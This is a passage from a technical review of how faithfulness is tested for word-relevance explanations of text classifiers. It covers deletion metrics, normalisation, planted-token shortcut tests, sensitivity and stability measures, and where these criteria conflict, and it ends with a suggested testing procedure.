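Edin and colleagues propose normalised AOPC, which measures where a score falls between the two limits for that model and text:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{highest}}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

(The formula printed in the paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but the paper's algorithm subtracts the lowest, as here.) In the invented example, the flawed explanation of model A now scores 0.96 and the correct explanation of model B scores 1.

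Finding the exact limits means trying every order of deletion. A 12-word text has about 479 million orders, though only 4,096 different sets of remaining words, so a program that stored the model's outputs would need far fewer runs than orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search:

1. Delete each word by itself and keep the few deletions with the largest effect, for example five.
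2. Extend each of these by every possible next word, and again keep the five partial orders with the largest total fall.
3. Continue until no words remain. The best complete order gives an estimate of the highest AOPC.
4. Repeat the search, keeping the smallest falls, to estimate the lowest.

Finding both limits for a 100-token text takes roughly 50,000 runs when five orders are kept at each step. Edin and colleagues report that this takes about a minute for BERT on one powerful graphics processor. A 512-token text takes about ten minutes. They choose how many orders to keep by doubling the number until the limits stop changing. Five was enough on most datasets, but classifiers of news articles needed 1,000. They suspect that some words in these articles matter only in combination, and that a search keeping few orders therefore discards the right one before its effect appears.

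### How much does the order of models change?

Edin and colleagues tested twelve public classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and GPT-2. The texts came from three sentiment datasets (Yelp, IMDB and SST-2), the sentence-pair task SNLI, and AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. They deleted every word of a text in turn by replacing it with the mask token. For sufficiency, they started with the least relevant words, so a lower score is better.

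The limits varied widely. On short Yelp reviews, the highest reachable AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

The next table gives the Kendall correlations between the rankings before and after normalisation on the longer texts. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

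| Dataset | Order of models, comprehensiveness | Order of models, sufficiency | Order of methods, comprehensiveness | Order of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Edin and colleagues say that normalisation can radically change results. That fits the results for AG News and for sufficiency on the sentiment datasets, where most sufficiency scores were below 0.1, so small shifts could reorder them. But for comprehensiveness on the sentiment datasets, a correlation of 0.87 to 0.93 means that only about 4 to 7 per cent of model pairs swapped places. AG News and SNLI each had only three models, which makes their correlations less stable.

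The order of explanation methods within one model changed less, and Edin and colleagues consider normalisation unnecessary for that comparison, though they don't rule out exceptions. Normalisation can't change the order for a single text, but it can when scores are averaged over many texts, because it gives a text whose AOPC can only vary between 0.20 and 0.30 as much weight as one whose AOPC can vary between 0.10 and 0.90.

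Rescaling doesn't make the altered texts more natural. The search sets its limits using masked texts and looks for the most extreme effect, so it may find a deletion order that exploits a model's odd reaction to masks. This could explain some of the remaining gaps between models. DecompX, a method that follows each token's contribution through a transformer's layers, reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 on Yelp for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's computation fits the assumptions of explanation methods less well, but they haven't tested this.

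The models may also need different replacements for the deleted words. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues used the token that marks the end of a text. On SNLI, GPT-2's scores were similar whether the most or the least relevant words were replaced first. They suspect that an end marker in mid-sentence disrupts the model whichever word it replaces, a problem that normalisation can't correct.

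### Texts that never change their label

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) advise against comparing models with such tests. They ranked words with integrated gradients and replaced them one by one with the unknown token until the predicted class changed. Their score, fidelity, is 100 minus the average percentage of tokens they had to replace. A text scores zero if its predicted class never changes.

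| Task | Fidelity, BERT | Fidelity, RoBERTa | Label never changed, BERT | Label never changed, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 49.1 | 45.5 | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments, toxicity | 30.4 | 11.8 | 9.0% | 86.0% |
| Civil Comments, toxicity | 10.3 | 5.0 | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| Tweets on climate change | 67.8 | 72.2 | 5.5% | 14.0% |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two classifiers performed about equally well, with macro-F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7, but BERT's fidelity was more than twice as high. The last two columns show why. If the texts that never changed score zero, the rest must average about 84 for RoBERTa and 33 for BERT. So RoBERTa needed far fewer replacements when its answer did change, and its overall score is low because of the comments where its answer stayed the same.

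An unchanged prediction was usually correct after words were deleted, because about 91 per cent of the comments were harmless and deleting words from a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. Crothers and colleagues therefore argue that RoBERTa's low score may reflect a strength.

Sentiment classifiers can behave this way too. One gave the review excerpt "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1 per cent probability of being positive. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered this to 71.7 per cent, but also replacing "The" and "and" raised it to 94.8 per cent. The explanation scored zero even though it ranked the three words that mattered most at the top.

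Crothers and colleagues measured how unusual the masked texts were by averaging the output of each model's second-last layer into one vector per text and finding its distance from the average vector for the original texts. The distance grew with the number of masks on every task and for both architectures, and the masked texts became more alike. On SST-2, where the sampled sentences averaged 12 tokens, two masks moved the vectors far from the originals. On the Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa's vectors moved less than BERT's, which may be why its labels changed less often. The distances don't prove that unfamiliarity changed the labels, though, since a vector should also move when a text loses content.

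### Deletion as an attack

Deleting top-ranked words works as an adversarial attack if it flips the prediction while the remaining text still belongs to its original class. In one news report about a Venezuelan recall vote, either masking "vote" or replacing it with "election" made a BERT classifier switch from "world news" to "business news".

If "superb" is the only praise in a review, a sentiment model should lose confidence when that word is deleted. If plenty of praise remains, a model that keeps its answer is behaving better than one that doesn't, but it gets a lower deletion score. Crothers and colleagues suggest calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking" instead of faithfulness.

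Crothers and colleagues also re-examined two claims from a smaller 2021 study by Yoo and Qi. Yoo and Qi had found that adversarial training, which adds attacked texts to the training data, raised faithfulness scores. They had also found lower scores for RoBERTa than for BERT and suggested that RoBERTa might be less interpretable. Crothers and colleagues trained 32 classifiers, one for each combination of two architectures, four tasks and four attacks.

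Neither finding held in general. On ordinary SST-2 sentences, adversarial training changed fidelity by less than 4 points, raising it in four cases and lowering it in four. It raised fidelity in all 16 toxicity comparisons, by 11 to 82 points, so the effect seems to depend on the task. After this training, RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on ordinary texts in 8 of 16 comparisons.

### Does pruning make explanations less faithful?

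Researchers still compare deletion scores between models. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) studied pruning, which removes parts of a model so that it needs less computation to run. They removed up to 16 of the 32 or 36 attention layers in each of five Llama, Mistral and Qwen language models, starting with the layers that changed their input least. They explained the predictions with LIME and KernelSHAP, then computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top 10 to 50 per cent of tokens in 200 texts per dataset.

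They concluded that pruning often makes explanations less faithful, even when accuracy holds up. Two of the four authors had also worked on normalised AOPC, but this study uses raw scores. The LIME results for three of the models on SST-2 show the difficulty:

| Attention layers removed | Llama-2 7B: accuracy | Llama-2 7B: comprehensiveness | Llama-3 8B: accuracy | Llama-3 8B: comprehensiveness | Qwen-3 8B: accuracy | Qwen-3 8B: comprehensiveness |
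|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.494 | 0.108 | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.919 | 0.354 |
| 1 | 0.491 | 0.200 | 0.819 | 0.092 | 0.908 | 0.355 |
| 4 | 0.491 | 0.233 | 0.799 | 0.062 | 0.856 | 0.298 |
| 8 | 0.491 | 0.123 | 0.763 | 0.123 | 0.913 | 0.359 |
| 12 | 0.491 | −0.012 | 0.690 | 0.160 | 0.800 | 0.310 |
| 16 | 0.491 | 0.246 | 0.491 | 0.238 | 0.843 | 0.280 |

Removing 16 layers from Llama-3 more than doubled its comprehensiveness but reduced its accuracy to chance. Llama-2's accuracy was at chance from the start and did not change, which suggests that it gave nearly every sentence the same answer, yet its comprehensiveness ranged from −0.012 to 0.246. These changes in comprehensiveness are hard to interpret as gains and losses in faithfulness.

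Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that lower confidence may explain part of the declines they found. If pruning lowers a two-class model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.70, deleting words until the model is evenly split lowers its confidence by 0.20 instead of 0.45, however good the explanation is. They also ranked the prompt's tokens along with the review's. Deleting part of "Is this sentence positive or negative?" could lower confidence because the model no longer has a clear task. They don't specify what, if anything, replaced the removed tokens.

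The results from Tropeano and colleagues show that pruning can change how a model responds to deletion without changing its accuracy much. Concluding that the explanations became less faithful would also require the highest and lowest reachable scores for each pruned model. The explanations' agreement with words that people had marked stayed fairly stable, which Tropeano and colleagues interpret as explanations remaining plausible while becoming less faithful. But the explanations could also have stayed about as good while the models' ranges of reachable scores shifted.

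### Can privacy improve explanations?

In *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025), Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues compared BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa models fine-tuned on original texts with the same models fine-tuned on privatised versions. They rewrote the texts under differential privacy, which adds randomness to limit how much a rewritten text reveals about its original. One method replaces words one at a time, another paraphrases the text with a language model, and a third adds noise to an internal representation of the whole text and generates a new text from it.

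They removed top-ranked tokens completely for one pair of scores and used Zhao and Aletras's soft deletion for another, because they were concerned about out-of-distribution inputs. But they report only a composite:

$$\text{composite}=\alpha\,\widehat{F_1}+(1-\alpha)\,\widehat{E}$$

Here $\widehat{F_1}$ is the rescaled classification score and $\widehat{E}$ is the average of the four rescaled deletion scores. The rescaling puts them all on a common scale, but it doesn't use the limits each model can reach on each text.

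Dhaini and colleagues conclude that privacy usually reduces explainability but sometimes improves it. They say the improvement is clearest at $\alpha=0.75$. In their discussion, they describe this as the setting that favours explainability, but their formula gives three quarters of the weight to classification at this setting.

Because the composite is a straight line in $\alpha$, the published averages for different values of $\alpha$ are enough to recover its two parts. The table compares the original texts with the privatised version that has the highest explanation part:

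| Dataset | Explanation part, original | Explanation part, best privatised | Classification part, original | Classification part, same privatised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Trustpilot reviews | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| AG News | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

On both sentiment datasets, the explanation part of the composite score was lower for every privatised version than for the original model. Where a privatised model had a better composite score on these datasets, the improvement came from the classification part. The sentiment averages therefore do not support the claim that privacy can improve explanations.

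The same problem affects their advice to prefer smaller models. On SST-2, the classification part comes to about 0.78 for the smaller models and 0.45 for the larger ones. The output of a classifier that has learned little may barely change whichever words are deleted, so its low deletion scores are weak evidence about the explanation method.

The average explanation part rose only on AG News. Edin and colleagues found that normalisation changed the models' order on comprehensiveness most on this dataset, so the rise could come from a change in the models' ranges.

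## How can a deletion result be checked against other evidence?

A tester can check a deletion result by comparing the same explanation methods in a test that doesn't delete their top-ranked words. The most direct check uses a classifier when the tester already knows what its predictions depend on. The toy arithmetic tasks from 2019 did this, but their networks processed numbers instead of reviews. Later work planted a cue in the training data of ordinary sentiment classifiers, so that testers would know something the predictions depended on.

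### Planting a word that decides the label

Classifiers sometimes learn simple rules by accident. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) mentions BERT classifiers that largely ignored the text of an IMDB review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Bastings and colleagues planted similar rules to find out which explanation methods reveal them.

For the simplest rule, they added two new tokens, #0 and #1, to the vocabulary and took these steps:

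1. They drew reviews from the original data and inserted one of the two tokens at a random position in each.
2. They set each label to match the token, whatever the review said.
3. They added these reviews to the original data, which made it 20 per cent larger, and trained a classifier on the mixture.
4. They trained a second classifier of the same kind on the original data alone.
5. They tested both classifiers on new reviews that all contained a planted token.

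The classifiers trained on the mixture got at least 99.7 per cent of these reviews right. The others got 50 per cent, which confirms that the rest of the text didn't reveal the label. The first group must therefore have used the token. That group's accuracy on ordinary reviews was at most 0.6 points lower on average, so they still worked as sentiment classifiers.

Two harder rules each involve a pair of tokens. In the context rule, #0 or #1 determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the order rule, #0 and #1 both appear, and whichever comes first determines the label. Bastings and colleagues also put single tokens from these pairs into some ordinary reviews without changing the labels, so one token alone did not reliably indicate the label.

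The table shows the results on SST-2. For the one-token rule, it gives the percentage of reviews in which a method ranked the planted token first. For the other rules, it gives the percentage of planted tokens that a method ranked in the top two.

| Explanation method | LSTM: one token | LSTM: context | LSTM: order | BERT: one token | BERT: context | BERT: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 95 | 50 | 51 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
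| Gradient times input | 100 | 76 | 92 | 29 | 58 | 31 |
| Integrated gradients, from zero vectors | 100 | 72 | 83 | 29 | 58 | 31 |
| Integrated gradients, from unknown tokens (LSTM) or mask tokens (BERT) | 100 | 87 | 71 | 71 | 58 | 71 |
| LIME, with unknown tokens | 100 | 84 | 85 | 98 | 88 | 77 |

"Gradient" here means the length of the gradient vector, which ranks words in the same order as sensitivity analysis. It was the best method in the table for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged.

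A method that could find one token did not always find two. On the longer IMDB reviews, gradient times input found the single token every time in the LSTM, but only 35 per cent of the tokens under the two-token context rule. In BERT, LIME found 77 per cent of the context-rule tokens, but a reader would have had to go an average of 97 places down its ranking to find both, compared with two places for the plain gradient.

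Small changes to a method's settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking the vector's length reduced the one-token result from 99 to 41 per cent, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. Starting integrated gradients from mask tokens instead of zero vectors raised it from 29 to 71 per cent. For LIME, replacing the unknown token with the mask token lowered the result for the context rule from 88 to 62 per cent. Bastings and colleagues point out that their classifiers' sentiment training included the unknown token but not the mask token. So the replacement problem also affects explanation methods that use altered inputs. Here, knowing the correct answer made it possible to see which setting worked better.

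However, a planted token is unusually easy to find because it overrides everything else in the review. Real opinions are often spread over many words that may repeat or reverse one another, so a method that reliably finds #1 may still score "not" and "good" inaccurately. Each result also comes from a single trained model.

A tester could use these classifiers to check a deletion test, although Bastings and colleagues did not run one on them. The planted labels were random, so about half agreed with the review's own sentiment. If a glowing review contains #1, deleting the token leaves a glowing review, and the model's confidence may hardly change even though the model would have followed the token if the two had disagreed. The tester should therefore use reviews whose text contradicts the token. If deleting some other word from such a review lowers confidence more than deleting the token does,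 the deletion test favours the wrong explanation.

### Hybrid documents and human highlights

Another check works with an ordinary classifier and needs no planted tokens. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) built hybrid documents from random fragments of different documents and had a network classify them. If the network classifies a hybrid of reviews as positive, the word that the explanation method ranks as most relevant should come from a positive review. The method's score is the share of hybrid documents in which the top-ranked word comes from a document of the predicted class.

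Poerner and colleagues ran this test on newsgroup posts and Yelp reviews. LIMSSE, their own variant of LIME, performed best. It learns from the model's outputs on short stretches of the text. LRP and DeepLIFT were the most consistent methods across this test and another on grammar. DeepLIFT passes the difference between the model's output on a text and its output on a reference input back through the model.

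Hybrid documents are only a rough check for sentiment explanations. A positive review can contain a complaint, so a word from the positive fragment isn't necessarily evidence for a positive prediction. If the document has equal amounts of positive and negative text, a method that picked words at random would also choose from the correct fragment about half the time.

Comparing an explanation with words that people have highlighted can mislead, because people mark the words that would persuade them. The surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so Poerner and colleagues think that classifiers probably learn it as a sign of that topic. LRP marked the name as relevant in one such post, but the human annotator didn't. Scoring against human highlights would penalize LRP for this, even though LRP may have correctly identified what the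 network used.

An explanation can also match people's judgments but be wrong about the model, as with the classifier that relied on a director's name while its explanation highlighted "wonderful". Agreement with people therefore measures plausibility, which can be useful if the highlights are meant to help people annotate text, but it can't confirm a deletion result.

### Nudging words instead of deleting them

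Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, proposed two further tests. The first, which they call sensitivity, keeps every word in place and changes the embeddings of the top-ranked ones slightly. It should not be confused with sensitivity analysis, which is an explanation method. For a set $R$ of top-ranked words, the test looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class:

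$$\epsilon_R=\min\lVert\delta\rVert\quad\text{such that}\quad f(e(x)+\delta)\neq f(e(x))$$

Here $e(x)$ contains the embeddings of the sentence, $f$ gives the predicted class, and $\delta$ may change only the embeddings of words in $R$. If the words matter, a small change to their embeddings should be enough to change the prediction, so a lower $\epsilon_R$ is better. Yin and colleagues estimate $\epsilon_R$ with a gradient-based adversarial attack and summarise the results for sets of different sizes.

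Their second test, stability, replaces words with synonyms while keeping the model's output nearly the same. It searches for the substitutions that most change the order of the relevance scores and reports the correlation between the old and new orders. A higher correlation is better, because the explanation should stay much the same if the model treats the original and altered sentences alike.

They ran both tests and the usual removal measures on 200 texts from each dataset, averaging over three trained models. These are the SST-2 results for BERT:

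| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | **0.562** | **0.208** | 0.626 | 0.458 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.498 | **0.208** | 0.655 | 0.604 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.286 | 0.711 | 0.729 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.277 | **0.542** | **0.853** |
| Gradient | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.546 | 0.850 |
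| Gradient times input | 0.257 | 0.371 | 0.814 | 0.336 |
| Random scores | 0.202 | 0.412 | 0.853 | −0.343 |

VaPGD, one of the methods Yin and colleagues introduced, shifts the word embeddings in several small steps that lower the model's score, then measures how far each embedding has moved. With a single step, it amounts to the plain gradient.

The methods that do best under deletion differ from those that do best under sensitivity, and the rankings differ even more for the bi-LSTM. On that model, VaPGD and the gradient had the two best sensitivity results but the two lowest comprehensiveness scores apart from the random baseline. Integrated gradients came second on comprehensiveness but last on sensitivity, again excluding the random baseline.

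Results on planted tokens don't consistently support either sensitivity or comprehensiveness. For BERT, the gradient ranks high on planted tokens and sensitivity, but behind LIME and integrated gradients on comprehensiveness. For the LSTM, it ranks last on both planted tokens and comprehensiveness. LIME does well on both planted tokens and deletion. The two groups of researchers trained their models separately, so this comparison can't show exactly why the results differ.

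One likely reason is that the gradient's length has no sign. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model classifies a review containing the word "hate" as positive. Deleting "hate" would hardly lower the model's confidence, but making it more negative might flip the prediction. A method that ranks "hate" highly therefore does well on sensitivity and badly on comprehensiveness. The missing sign matters less with planted tokens, because the method only has to find tokens that support the label.

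The sensitivity test also favours methods that resemble it. Take a linear two-class classifier that predicts "positive" when its score $s(x)$ is above zero, and let $w_t$ be the weights applied to word $t$. For a positive prediction, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is

$$\epsilon_R=\frac{s(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t\in R}\lVert w_t\rVert^2}}$$

The gradient for word $t$ is $w_t$, so ranking words by gradient length gives the best possible result. Gradient times input does the same when the test deletes words by replacing their vectors with zeros. In a real network, VaPGD is even closer to the test, because both follow the gradient for several steps. Its better result is therefore weak evidence that it is more faithful overall.

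Stability has a different limitation, because an explanation method can be stable without depending on the model at all. For example, a method that always ranked words by their position in the sentence would be perfectly stable. Instability is more informative, but Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it needs further analysis because either the model or the explanation method could cause it.

### When the criteria disagree

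Removal measures can contradict one another even on a simple sentence. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, compared four explanations of a model's prediction for "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked worst by sufficiency but best by the share of words that had to be removed before the label changed. The leave-one-out explanation ranked best on the first measure and worst on the second.

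Chan and colleagues also introduced diagnosticity, which Zhao and Aletras later used. It measures how often a test scores a real explanation above a random one. For BERT on SST, diagnosticity was 75.4 per cent for comprehensiveness and 71.0 per cent for sufficiency. It was 14.8 per cent for a test that checked only whether deleting the top word changed the label, presumably because the label usually stayed the same for both explanations.

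These figures are much higher than those Zhao and Aletras reported, probably in part because Chan and colleagues kept negative values and so had fewer ties. Even so, the real explanation did not get the better comprehensiveness score about a quarter of the time, so a good score on one sentence is only weak evidence for an explanation.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such conflicts don't require a badly behaved model. Besides comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they consider infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that the relevance scores predict and the change that occurs. They constructed a model with four features whose score never falls when a feature is added, and gave three explanations of the same output:

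| Relevance scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. The first explanation, which consists of the leave-one-out scores, gets a perfect infidelity score because the example measures infidelity by removing one feature at a time. It comes last on the other two criteria, which involve removing or keeping two features together.

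This proof shows that the criteria can conflict and doesn't measure how often they do. Shanklin and colleagues don't name a best criterion, but they want testers to justify their choice by the explanation's form, the rules it must follow and its purpose.

One analysis of the notices that US lenders must send to people refused credit gives good reasons to compare an applicant with someone close to the approval threshold. How to rank reasons that affect the decision only in combination remains unsettled. For a sentiment classifier, the same approach would favour comprehensiveness if a developer wants to know which words a prediction depends on, and sufficiency if an editor wants a short extract that supports the label.

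### What a study should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use relevance scores. It is based on the five choices in their survey, which apply to sentiment explanations as follows:

| Choice | What to state for a sentiment explanation |
|---|---|
| Value function | What the model receives when a word is absent |
| Reference | The input with which the method compares the sentence, such as a sequence of zero vectors or mask tokens |
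| Path | For integrated gradients, the route from the reference to the sentence |
| Perturbation distribution | For LIME or leave-one-out, how the method alters the text |
| Conservation rule | For LRP, how relevance is divided at each step |

Leaving out one of these details can make a result impossible to interpret. "Integrated gradients on BERT" could mean the version that found 29 per cent of the single planted tokens or the one that found 71 per cent. Sarpong and Commey don't consider the scores' dependence on the reference a fault, because researchers can use different references to answer different questions. It becomes a problem when researchers don't state the reference or present their scores as the only correct ones.

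They also recommend using several kinds of test and reporting where the results differ. One easy addition is to check, as Pham and colleagues did, that the relevance scores change when the model's weights are randomized. A method has to pass this check, but passing doesn't show that its scores are useful.

### A procedure for a deletion test

For a comparison of explanation methods on one sentiment classifier, a tester could proceed as follows:

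1. **State the replacement.** Say exactly what the model receives in place of a deleted word, including the attention mask and the positions of later words. "Zero" is not enough. Also state the target class, the number of words deleted and the settings of each explanation method.
2. **Repeat the test with a second replacement that none of the compared methods uses.** If leave-one-out uses the padding token and LIME uses the unknown token, the second test could set the attention mask to 0. If the winner changes, report both results and don't declare an overall winner.
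3. **Include random deletion.** Delete the same number of words in several random orders for each review, with the same replacement, and report how much the results vary.
4. **Report positive and negative reviews separately, along with the prediction on an empty input.** Measure the empty prediction separately for each replacement.
5. **Add a planted cue.** Train a copy of the classifier on data with a planted token, confirm that it uses the token, and record how often each method ranks the token first. Include a two-token rule as well. Then run the deletion test on reviews whose text contradicts the planted label.

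The first four steps require no new training. The fifth requires at least two classifiers, one trained with the planted token and one without. Its result applies only indirectly to the original classifier, because the one trained with the token has learned an extra rule. Even so, if a method scores best on the deletion test under both replacements but misses the planted token, a developer shouldn't rely on it to find hidden rules in a classifier of that kind.
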